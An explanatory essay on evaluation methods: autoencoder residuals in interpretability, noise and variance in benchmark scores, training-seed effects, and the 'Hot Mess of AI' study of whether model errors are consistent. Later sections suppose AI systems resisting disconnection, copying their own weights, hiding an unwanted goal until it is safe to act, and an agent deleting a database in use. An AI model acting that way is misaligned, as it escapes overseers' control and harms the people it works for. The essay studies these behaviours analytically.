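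Patching gives better evidence, because an error node from another real sentence is much less unnatural than an average. When the researchers copied error nodes from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, the model shifted towards the verb that suited the sentence the nodes came from. This shift would be hard to explain if the errors contained nothing about the subject.

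The researchers also removed the error nodes and then restored about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values. This raised faithfulness from 0.13 to about 0.8. Much of the residual's effect must therefore pass through features that the autoencoders find only in later layers.

### Missed features or wrong assumptions?

The earlier error nodes may contain ordinary features that the autoencoders missed. The researchers doubt this, because about a dozen autoencoders in a row would all have had to miss something as common as whether a noun is singular or plural. They think it more likely that the model builds up some features over several layers, so that an autoencoder for any one layer gets only partly built versions of them. An autoencoder covering many layers might have shown which explanation is right, but they couldn't get one to train well.

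We can also ask what happens to the residual as autoencoders grow. If it consisted only of missed features, it should shrink towards zero. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the formula that Engels and colleagues fitted:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 m^(−0.317)

where m is again the number of features. This gives 31% unexplained for 16,384 features and 22% for about a million, but it never goes below 18.6%. The floor is an extrapolation, and a different kind of autoencoder might not have one.

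If the error has a floor, part of the activation may have no structure for an autoencoder to find. A control experiment by Gao and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues describe, makes this plausible. Autoencoders trained on random numbers, which have no pattern, improved very little as they grew. Judging by the fitted rates, each doubling of the number of features reduced the error by about 3%, compared with 16% for activations from GPT-2.

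But a floor could also mean that the activity has a structure the autoencoder isn't built to represent. Sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that each feature is a single direction, that only a few features are active at once, and that each can be found within one layer. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Two directions are enough to describe a circle, but autoencoders tend to cover such shapes with many features that each respond to a small part. A researcher who examined those features one by one could miss the circle, even if the reconstruction was good.

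Researchers can test these possibilities by changing one assumption at a time and checking whether the residual shrinks. Engels and colleagues kept the directions an autoencoder had learned but used a better method to choose which to activate. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the encoder's bad choices are probably not the main source of the nonlinear part. In a separate test, features from earlier parts of the network predicted up to about 10% of the residual, which gives some support to the idea that some features develop across layers.

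The residual is probably a mixture. The results with medical text are good evidence that some of it is missed features. For the rest, nobody has yet shown how much is unstructured, how much has structure that the method can't capture, and how much the autoencoder introduces.

### Does a good reconstruction explain anything?

Ameisen and colleagues accept that even if researchers eliminated the residual, the replacement model could still work differently from the original, since two systems can produce the same activity in different ways.

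*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested cross-layer transcoders on a small artificial network whose workings were already known. The network reached its answers in several steps, but the transcoder could reproduce its behaviour by adding up one-step shortcuts. It is as if a model worked out that Lyon is in France and that France uses the euro, but the graph showed "Lyon" leading straight to "euro". The usual penalties for activating too many features can encourage such shortcuts, and there is preliminary evidence of the same problem in transcoders trained on real language models.

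Shortcuts also inflate the replacement score, because a shorter path has fewer chances to pass through an error node. Some of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.61 could therefore come from graphs that leave out real steps.

Even when the aim is only to describe the activity, a high share of variance explained doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the directions that make it up. Shi and colleagues report a test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions. Two popular types of autoencoder, with 3,200 features each, explained about 67% of the variance, but their features came close to only three of the true directions. Another type recovered nearly all of them.

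Researchers usually reply that they don't rely on reconstruction alone. They also change a feature in the real model and check whether the effects match their predictions, which is Woodward's test for a difference-maker. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graphs was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs ranked the effects perfectly. They also made the same changes in the real model and in its replacement. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more and more in the layers after that. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to a feature's effects in nearby layers, but a poor guide to its effects many layers later.

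Some intervention tests are too easy. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. On one test of editing facts inside a model, these scored 0.73 and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72. Because nearly random directions did as well as learned ones, passing this test can't show that the model itself uses the learned ones. Makelov and colleagues used a stricter test, in which only a few edits could be made to switch which of two people the model names at the end of a sentence. On that test, an autoencoder with random directions did much worse than trained ones.

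So intervention tests are a good reply to the objection when random directions fail the same tests. They also show that an account can leave out most of the variance and still explain a particular behaviour. Changing single persona features changed how misaligned GPT-4o was, and this result doesn't depend on how well the other features reconstruct the model's activity. The residual is a problem when changing it would change the behaviour being explained. For the scrambled malware request, it very likely would, because the graph contains the features involved in the refusal but almost nothing about what activated them.

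## When may an evaluator call a difference in scores noise?

Evaluators can measure the variation in a score, even though they can't delete all of it the way interpretability researchers can delete a residual to see whether the model still works.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. In one setup, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 21.4% of the problems in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. Across all 12 setups, the worst and best runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Developers often report improvements of two or three points from a single run, and some of these improvements may only reflect a lucky run.

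This variation is a nuisance when ranking models, but someone deciding whether to rely on an agent needs to study it. One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every problem, those figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. So it must solve some problems nearly always and others almost never, which the average doesn't show.

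An average score can also stay steady while the behaviour it summarises varies. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent on 32 test cases. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but on 16 of the cases the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. An evaluator ranking agents may call that variation noise, but a developer should check those cases for fragile behaviour.

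### Variation from questions and from answers

Meta's Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a model's results into two parts. Prediction variance arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Data variance arises because some questions are harder than others, so a different set of questions would have given a different score. If each answer is simply right or wrong, and p is the model's probability of getting a particular question right, then

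total variance = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p)

The first term is the data variance and the second is the prediction variance.

Suppose a test has 200 questions, and a model answers each question in one half correctly 90% of the time and each question in the other half correctly 50% of the time. Its average score is 70%. The prediction variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. Each question's probability differs from the average by 0.2, so the data variance is 0.2², or 0.04. The total variance is 0.21.

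From these we can calculate the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured score tends to be from the model's long-run average. For n questions and k attempts at each, it is

√[(data variance + prediction variance / k) / n]

If we care only about these particular 200 questions, we leave out the data variance.

| Attempts per question | Standard error for these 200 questions | Standard error for questions of this kind |
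|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 points |

The standard error in the last column never falls below 1.4 points, however many attempts we allow. We need more questions to reduce it further.

The middle column applies to a driving test with published questions, or to a list of open problems in mathematics that we want solved. Most tests are meant to measure a broader ability, so the last column applies to them. Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents, for basing their error bars only on the variation between runs. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images and video, avoids this mistake. It reports standard deviations below 0.5 points for one model's scores across three sampling seeds at temperature 0, but warns against using these figures to compare models, because the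 choice of questions matters more.

With one attempt per question, we can't separate the two variances. A model that always gets the same 140 questions right and the other 60 wrong also scores 70% with a total variance of 0.21, all of it data variance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about tests graded by another language model. A single run of such a test isn't enough to calculate its noise floor, the level below which differences can't be distinguished from random variation.

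*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the same division to measure agents' inconsistency. Its measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the data variance as a share of the total variance. In our example this is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19, so most of the variation comes from the model's inconsistency on individual questions. For the model that always repeats its results, the correlation is 1.

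### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model is 5 percentage points more likely than the first to get each question right, so its probabilities are 95% and 55%. The standard error of the difference between their scores depends on how we run the test.

| | One attempt per question | Ten attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Each model gets its own 200 questions | 4.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Both models get the same 200 questions | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |

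In a paired comparison, both models get the same questions, so neither can benefit from an easier set. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. A 5-point lead in a paired comparison would therefore be significant with ten attempts but not with one.

Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. If we ignore the pairing and allow one attempt per question, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. With pairing and many attempts, 2 to 4 points are enough.

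Wang measured these variances for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found two patterns. First, the total variance of the difference between two models is easy to predict. If both models score about p on average and answer each question once, this variance is usually close to p(1 − p). For our invented test, this rule would give a standard error of 3.2 points instead of 4.0, because real models tend to have more questions that they nearly always get right or nearly always get wrong. A reader can therefore estimate a rough error bar for a published score from the score and the number of questions.

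Second, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when both models get the same questions. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the standard error from the data was typically less than half the standard error from the predictions. Developers can therefore often detect much smaller improvements by running the same test several times. This pattern has exceptions, and all the tests scored answers for correctness, so it may not hold for other kinds of test.

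A statistically significant difference can still be unimportant. Wang imagines two models, one that answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 90% of the time. If each model answers every question many times and submits its most common answer, both will score close to 100%.

### What retraining does to a score

So far, the models themselves have stayed the same. A developer who wants to know which training method is better must also allow for the variation in scores caused by the training seed.

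In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks comparing versions of the training data by the models' scores on a Greek test before they trained on one version three times, changing only the training seed.

| Training seed | Average score | Score on logic | Answers without the requested final line |
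|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The average scores were up to 7.7 points apart. The usual error bar for a test with 1,000 questions, which reflects only the choice of questions, was ±3.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the variation from training as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and it would be fairer to compare that with the standard deviation of the three scores, 4.4 points. But with only three runs, they calculate that the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

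They withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. In one case, a model trained on examples selected for better reasoning scored 69.5, while one trained on the same number of randomly picked examples scored 69.0. They would have needed about 11 runs of each method to reliably detect their largest difference between methods, 6.3 points.

One effect did reach statistical significance. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while nine that also received ordinary conversations averaged 66.7. If the type of training made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. However, the runs also used different versions of the data, and the evidence for an effect of training type was much weaker after accounting for that.

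Adding more questions would not have solved the problem. Random variation in separate answers tends to cancel out over a long test, but a training seed can change many answers in the same direction. The model with seed 43 left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers, and it would probably do so about as often on a longer test.

Other studies suggest that the effect of the seed varies. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) and *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), which deals with ancient languages, both found that training seeds and the choice of test items caused similar amounts of variation. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1.3 billion weights differed widely in accuracy when trained with different seeds, even with the data in the same order. So we can't ignore training seeds or account for them by simply doubling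 the usual error bar.

Wang objects to using variation between training seeds as the general standard of significance. Some seeds may make training fail completely, and the resulting model really is worse than a successful one, so the difference between them can be highly significant. This doesn't conflict with Kirouane and Petrocheilos's finding, which concerns a different claim.

| Claim | What could have turned out differently |
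|---|---|
| This model is better on these questions | The answers |
| This model is better on questions of this kind | The answers and the questions |
| This training method is better | The answers, the questions and the training seeds |

If the developers are choosing between the models with seeds 42 and 43, they should not dismiss the 7.5-point gap as noise, but if they are evaluating their training method, the gap is noise, because both models were trained with the same method. A small p-value doesn't remove the need for more runs. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, a statistical test on two single runs can describe those runs correctly without showing that the methods differ.

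### Which tests are worth using?

Developers often train small models on several datasets to decide which one to use for a large model. A test is useful for this if it ranks the datasets in the same order at both sizes. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to identify such tests without much compute.

They define a test's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last few checkpoints of training, also divided by the average. Suppose a group of models scores between 30 and 42, with an average of 36, and a typical model's scores over those checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.6. The signal is 12/36 and the noise is 0.6/36, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

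Using checkpoints avoids training the same model many times. Heineman and colleagues checked this shortcut by training 20 models with a billion weights each. Ten differed in their initial weights and ten in the order of their training data. Tests that varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between these models. This shows that checkpoints are good for finding the noisier tests, but not that the two kinds of variation are the same size.

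They then took models trained on 25 datasets and checked how often the smaller models ranked two datasets in the same order as the billion-weight models did. Neither signal nor noise predicted this agreement well by itself, but the ratio between them accounted for about 63% of its variance between tests. A high ratio is therefore a reason to trust a small experiment when choosing data for a larger one. It doesn't explain why one dataset is better or show whether the test measures the ability it is named after.

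Sometimes we can trace much of a test's noise to the scoring method, as with some of the sudden jumps in ability. When Heineman and colleagues scored answers to Minerva MATH, a set of maths problems, as right or wrong, the signal-to-noise ratio was 1.9, and rankings of pairs of datasets based on small models were correct only 51% of the time. When they scored the same models by how much probability they gave to the correct answer, the ratio rose to 88.6 and the rankings were correct 90% of the time.

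They also suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions. In the MMLU exam, ten of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is only weak evidence, because MMLU has 57 subjects and we would expect an overlap of about seven by chance.

### A difference that isn't significant

A difference can be real without being statistically significant, though many people attribute non-significant differences to chance. In the invented comparison, the second model was 5 points better on every question. If both models answered the same 200 questions once, the difference would be significant only about one time in four. The other three times, an evaluator who attributed it to chance would miss a real improvement.

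A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference and all the other assumptions behind the test were correct. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that it can't be the probability that chance alone produced the result, because the calculation assumes that chance was acting alone. *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016) likewise says that a p-value describes how the data relate to a hypothetical explanation, and "is not a statement about the explanation itself."

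In *A small p-value indicates it's improbable that the results are due to chance alone*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2016) defends the looser wording used in her title. She argues that researchers who say this usually mean, correctly, that such results would rarely occur if there were no real effect. But she accepts that drawing a conclusion about the effect also requires a principle. Hers is that data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false.

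By the same principle, a non-significant result is evidence against a difference that the test would probably have detected. With ten attempts per question, our test would detect a 5-point lead about 98% of the time. If it found no significant difference, we would have good evidence that the second model was not 5 points better. It could still be 1 point better, so we couldn't say that the models were equal.

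### Measured but not explained

We can measure a variance very accurately without knowing what causes it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a case in which engineers found one cause. They ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench with six different limits on computing resources such as memory. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strictest limits and 2.1% with three times the resources. The change in scores over this range was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), and Anthropic describes it as within noise.

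Calling the difference noise is reasonable when the question is how good the model is. The limits still had an effect, since they clearly caused crashes, but Anthropic found that most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. When the engineers removed the limits, the score was 6 points higher than under the strictest limits, which was a significant difference.

The differences between training seeds had a pattern too. In one case, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that a model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. With the new seed, the model answered "unknown" instead, while its results on the other kinds of statement hardly changed. An evaluator who is comparing training methods can call this difference noise, but for one who wants to know why the model fails at logic, the switch to "unknown" is an obvious place to start.

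Dividing a variance into parts doesn't divide up its causes either. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin compares two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't say how much of the wall is due to each. The philosopher Robert Northcott has since extended this criticism, arguing that the analysis of variance is a poor way to measure the strength of causes.

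A model's answer likewise depends on the question and the random draw together. Wang tested models on CRUXEval, a set of questions about code, and compared prediction noise, which is the variation between a model's answers to the same question, with data noise, which is the variation between questions. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, although the total was about the same. The questions were the same at both temperatures, so their share of the variance can't be a fixed measure of how much they matter.

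Lewontin also shows that removing one source of variation can increase the total. Something similar may have happened to Bjarnason and colleagues. When they set the temperature to 0 for one agent, which removes the random draw, the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. (With only ten runs at each setting, the increase could itself be chance.)

### Does an evaluator need to know the cause?

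An evaluator can reply that to find out which of two models is better, we need to know how much their scores vary, not why. Mayo argues that, in science generally, if we can produce an effect repeatedly by independent methods, we have good evidence that it is real before we know its source. Doctors can learn from a randomised trial that a drug works long before anyone finds out how.

This reply justifies most ordinary uses of the word "noise" in testing. But it assumes that the cause of the variation doesn't favour one of the models, and we sometimes have to investigate the cause to check this. For example, one Terminal-Bench task requires some statistical modelling. Some models begin by installing large software packages, which use up the memory if the limit is tight, while others write the necessary mathematics themselves. A tight limit therefore favours the models that write their own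 mathematics, and repeating the test doesn't remove that advantage.

Flawed tasks can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another programming test, are broken. Some have checks that reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. If a check rejects a correct solution every time, repeating the task will only make the wrong score look more precise.

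Anthropic recommends treating leads of less than 3 points on such tests with scepticism until we know the models were tested under the same conditions. That is sensible, but 3 points is a rule of thumb based largely on one test. A lead of 2 points could be real on a long test with many attempts and matching conditions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, however, saw a gap of more than 7 points that came only from the training seed.

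## Does dividing errors into bias and variance say why a model fails?

Evaluators usually repeat a test to get a more precise score, but Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, repeated tests to learn what kind of mistakes models make. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal. A system that steadily pursues the wrong goal might get around one safeguard after another, whereas an erratic one would cause harm more like industrial accidents.

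The idea comes from a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author of the study, who doubted that AI systems would become more single-minded as they became more intelligent. He asked five researchers to rank 60 organisms, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others to rank them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single set of goals accounts for what they do. Within each category, the more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent. But the judges disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein notes that a crow's behaviour may seem less coherent than a sea anemone's only because the crow is cleverer and its reasons are harder for us to make out.

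### Splitting an error in two

The 2026 study replaces these opinions with a measurement, based on an old formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its separate answers scatter around that average. Statisticians normally apply the formula to a model that they train many times. Hägele and colleagues apply it to one trained model that answers the same question many times. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

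error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

If the ratio of variance to error is 0, the model gives the same answer every time. If it is 1, the average answer is right and all the error comes from inconsistency. For a whole test, the ratio is the total variance across all the questions divided by the total error.

Suppose a question has four options and the right one is A. A model picks A 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% of the time each. To use the Brier score, we write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The right answer is then (1, 0, 0, 0) and the model's average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so

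bias² = (1 − 0.4)² + 3 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.48

An answer of A is at a squared distance of 0.48 from the average, and each of the other answers is at 0.88. Therefore

variance = 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.72

The total error is 1.2, and 0.72 is 60% of that.

| The model's answers when A is right | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40% of the time, B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
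| A 40% of the time, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 90% of the time, B, C and D about 3% each | 0.01 | 0.19 | 93% |
| Every time, a probability of 40% for A and 20% for each of the others | 0.48 | 0 | 0% |

Two of these models pick A 40% of the time. If we took each model's most common answer over many attempts, the model that spreads its errors would be right and the model that favours B would be wrong. The model that is right 90% of the time has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure depends on the kind of errors a model makes, not on how many it makes.

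The last row matters because Hägele and colleagues asked the OpenAI and Anthropic models to give a probability for each option, so that they could express uncertainty. A model that guesses among the options gets 60%, while one that states the same uncertainty every time gets 0%. (The main results use another formula, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The Brier version gave similar patterns.)

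### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025. The tasks were MMLU, GPQA (a harder set of science questions), the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question.

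They sorted the questions by how much a model wrote before answering, or by how many actions it took on a programming problem. In general, the longer the model reasoned or acted, the less consistent its errors were. They could only measure how much the answers varied on the open-ended safety questions, because those have no single right answer to measure bias from. This variation also mostly rose with length.

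Models also write more about hard questions, so length might only be a sign of difficulty. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those longer and shorter than the median. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent.

The results for model size were mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models also became less consistent on the hardest questions as size increased, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show this pattern on MMLU.

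Model size had a clearer effect in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

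Averaging several answers makes the errors more consistent. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging left the bias unchanged and divided the variance by the number of answers averaged. In the worked example, averaging six answers at a time would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.12 and error-incoherence from 60% to 20%.

### One rule behind four answers

Evaluators often put a few solved examples in the prompt before the question. Suppose the model in the worked example always copies the letter of the last solved example. The evaluators use ten sets of examples and ask the question three times with each set. The last answer is A in four of the sets, B in two, C in two and D in two. The model therefore picks A in 12 of the 30 attempts and each wrong option in six. Bias² is still 0.48, variance is still 0.72 and error-incoherence is still 60%.

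Yet each of the 18 errors has an identifiable cause. If the evaluators replace the last example with one whose answer is A, the model answers A, so the last example makes a difference to the answer. The model follows one simple rule without exception. If the evaluators had used a single set of examples, the variance would have been zero and any error would have counted entirely as bias. So the division depends on what the evaluators vary as well as on the model.

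Hägele and colleagues used this design on GPQA and MMLU, with ten randomly chosen sets of examples and three answers for each, so their variance combines the effect of the examples with the effect of sampling. For GPQA, they report separately how often answers changed when they only resampled and how often the most common answer changed with the examples, but the error-incoherence figure combines both effects. On the safety questions, they only resampled the answers.

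In the artificial task, there was variance without any chance in the model's choices. The transformers ran at temperature 0, so each starting point determined the whole path that followed. The researchers compared where the transformers finished from 4,096 different starting points.

### A borrowed word

Hägele and colleagues first called their measure "incoherence". In everyday English, an incoherent person rambles or contradicts themselves, and the study measures neither. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the study and its publicity shift between the technical sense and the everyday one. A commenter there recalls a 1976 essay describing the same mistake, in which AI researchers name something in their programs after a familiar human trait, study it, and then announce discoveries about the trait.

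The word "incoherence" suggests more than was measured, whereas the doctors' "dormitive virtue" was merely uninformative. Someone who reads that a model's errors are 60% incoherent may conclude that the model is confused or has no stable aims, though the calculation used only the model's final answers.

RobertM gives two examples of how much the senses differ. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly "coherent", while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely "incoherent", although it is hardly ever wrong. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken model, but replies that the measure describes the make-up of the errors, not their number. He would also much prefer the nearly perfect model to one whose errors were mostly bias, because any wrong goal the nearly perfect model pursued would probably change from one run to the next.

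One of the study's authors conceded in the comments that the word "incoherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. This author distinguished such consistency from making few errors, and from making errors that fit together within a single run. Hägele and colleagues have since switched to "error incoherence" in their blog post and much of the current paper, although the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence". The new term is clumsier but better, because it makes clear that the subject is errors.

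They also disagree about model size. RobertM argues that the abstract is selective when it reports that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", because in most experiments their errors were at least as consistent as those of smaller models. Sohl-Dickstein answers that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings in the main comparison show incoherence clearly rising with size. However, one of these is his 2023 survey of opinions and the other is the artificial task. Only the third setting measures the errors of actual language models, and its result was mixed. The revised blog post describes the relationship as inconsistent, which seems right.

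### Does longer reasoning cause inconsistency?

The link with length is the study's most reliable finding, but Hägele and colleagues say they didn't investigate its mechanism. One of their two reasons for expecting the link is that a language model moves from state to state as it writes, and very few possible systems of this kind steadily pursue a fixed goal. RobertM quotes a reply by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 that very few such systems produce grammatical English either. Sohl-Dickstein agrees and says this is his point, since developers have to work for every useful property. But training does produce grammatical English, so we can't infer from a property's rarity how hard it is to train.

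The more promising reason is that small deviations add up over a long run unless something corrects them. If an agent had a 1% chance of going off course at each step and never recovered, it would stay on course for 100 steps only about 37% of the time. The runs that strayed might end up in many different places, which would explain why longer runs vary more. Researchers could test this by giving the model a way to correct itself and seeing whether the variation shrinks.

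The data also fit other explanations. A commenter on RobertM's post thinks the result is trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and there is no reason to expect more misaligned goals. But the commenter assumes that all mistakes are variance, when a mistake that a model makes every time counts as bias.

Another critic on LessWrong has a better objection to the comparison of longer and shorter attempts at the same question. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the answer options, while a long chain could lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of how the question is built. A model may also write more on the attempts where it happens to be undecided, in which case length would be correlated with inconsistency without causing it.

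To choose between these accounts, we need to change the length of the reasoning and see how error-incoherence responds. Hägele and colleagues came closest to doing this when they raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If length itself caused incoherence, we would expect it to rise. They think a larger budget may help a model backtrack and correct its errors. But the companies don't reveal how the setting works, so it may change more than the length.

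However, when Ghosal and colleagues made models think for longer by inserting the word "Wait" into their reasoning, the answers became more varied. So the effect of extra reasoning seems to depend on how the model uses it. Hägele and colleagues looked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" without it being inserted. On MMLU, models that wrote it more often on a question made less consistent errors, but on GPQA there was no clear relationship.

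### Different failures in the same figure

A third critic on LessWrong argues that error-incoherence groups together failures with different causes, and proposes tests to separate them. For example, an agent asked to tidy up a company's files might delete a database that is in use because it lost track of a warning it had read thousands of tokens earlier, because it never checked whether the database was in use, or because it considered everything relevant and still made a bad choice.

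| What went wrong | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lost track of the warning | Repeat the warning just before the decision | The agent leaves the database alone |
| The agent never checked | Offer it an explicit way to ask for more information | It asks, and then leaves the database alone |
| The agent knew and chose badly | Make both changes | It still deletes the database |

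The critic expects the first two changes to prevent most failures, and thinks lost information is the main reason errors become less consistent over long runs. Nobody has reported results from these tests yet. In principle they are good tests for difference-makers, but repeating a warning also emphasises it, so the repetition might change the decision of an agent that remembered the warning but gave it too little weight.

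These failures don't correspond to the division into bias and variance. An agent that never checks anything may delete the database on every attempt, which would be pure bias. One that has lost track of the warning may delete it on only some attempts. To repair either agent, its developers need to know which of these failures occurred, and they can't learn that from error-incoherence.

Bias also has more than one cause. Hägele and colleagues divide it into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers wanted. When a model repeats a wrong answer on a science quiz, the most likely reason is that it has learned something false. Sometimes, though, the answer key is wrong, as it is for some MMLU questions. The researchers assume for simplicity that the key has no mistakes, so if a model always gives the true answer to a question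 with a wrong key, its error is counted as pure bias.

### What we can predict from it

Error-incoherence is a good guide to what will happen if we try again. This is clearest in the programming tasks, where the researchers recorded which of a problem's unit tests, or small automatic checks, each attempt passed. If we pick a failed check at random from one problem's runs and run the agent again, the probability that the check will now pass is the error-incoherence for that problem. For example, suppose one check passes in 90% of runs and another never passes. Their variances are 0.09 and 0, and their errors are 0.1 and 1, so error-incoherence is 0.09/1.1, or about 8%. It is this low because most of the failures are on the check that never passes, and running the agent again won't fix those.

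A developer can use this to decide whether to run several attempts or look for a consistent fault. But the prediction holds only if we repeat the task the way the evaluators did. If we kept the same examples in the prompt, the model that copied the last letter would give the same wrong answer every time. With a new set of examples, it would have a 40% chance of getting the question right.

### Inconsistent errors and hidden goals

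Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently rather than by pursuing a stable goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI system that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. In the revised post, they call their results "a piece of evidence" that failures may look like this.

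But a system can have a stable goal and still behave inconsistently. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy is to choose at random, so a player who wants only to win will make different moves from game to game and lose in different ways. A commenter makes this point about games in general. Similarly, an agent trying to copy its own weights to another computer might try a different method each time and usually fail. Consistent errors don't show that a system has a goal either, since a program that answers B to every question has none.

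The hardest case is a model that hides an unwanted goal until it can safely act on it. Sohl-Dickstein holds that the framework covers this case, because the model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which counts as bias. RobertM, in an exchange with a different commenter, suggests that such a model would look friendly and "incoherent" while researchers were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein is right about the definition if the measurements include situations in which the model acts on its goal. But on a science quiz, the hidden goal might never affect an answer. The formula would then divide only the model's ordinary mistakes into bias and variance, and those mistakes could be as inconsistent as any other model's. Hägele and colleagues accept that needing well-defined right answers limits what they can measure about hidden objectives.

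Inconsistent answers are still some evidence about a model's goals when the question is one where those goals would affect the answer. In one of the safety questions, Claude Sonnet 4 had to choose between two responses to the prospect of disconnection, and it switched between them on almost every attempt. (The researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest.) A model that firmly intended to resist disconnection, and had no reason to hide it, would be unlikely to answer like that. We still don't know why it switched. One could take the first few sentences of its reasoning from an attempt that ended in one response, have the model continue from there many times, and see whether it now reaches that response consistently. If it did, the next step would be to examine those sentences.

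## When is it reasonable to stop looking and call a behaviour chance or unexplained?

Nobody can trace every odd answer to its source, so developers have to stop looking at some point. Suppose an AI agent that handles a company's email sends a confidential file to the wrong person, and a team spends a week looking for the cause without finding it. The team might say the leak was "just random", which could mean any of three things.

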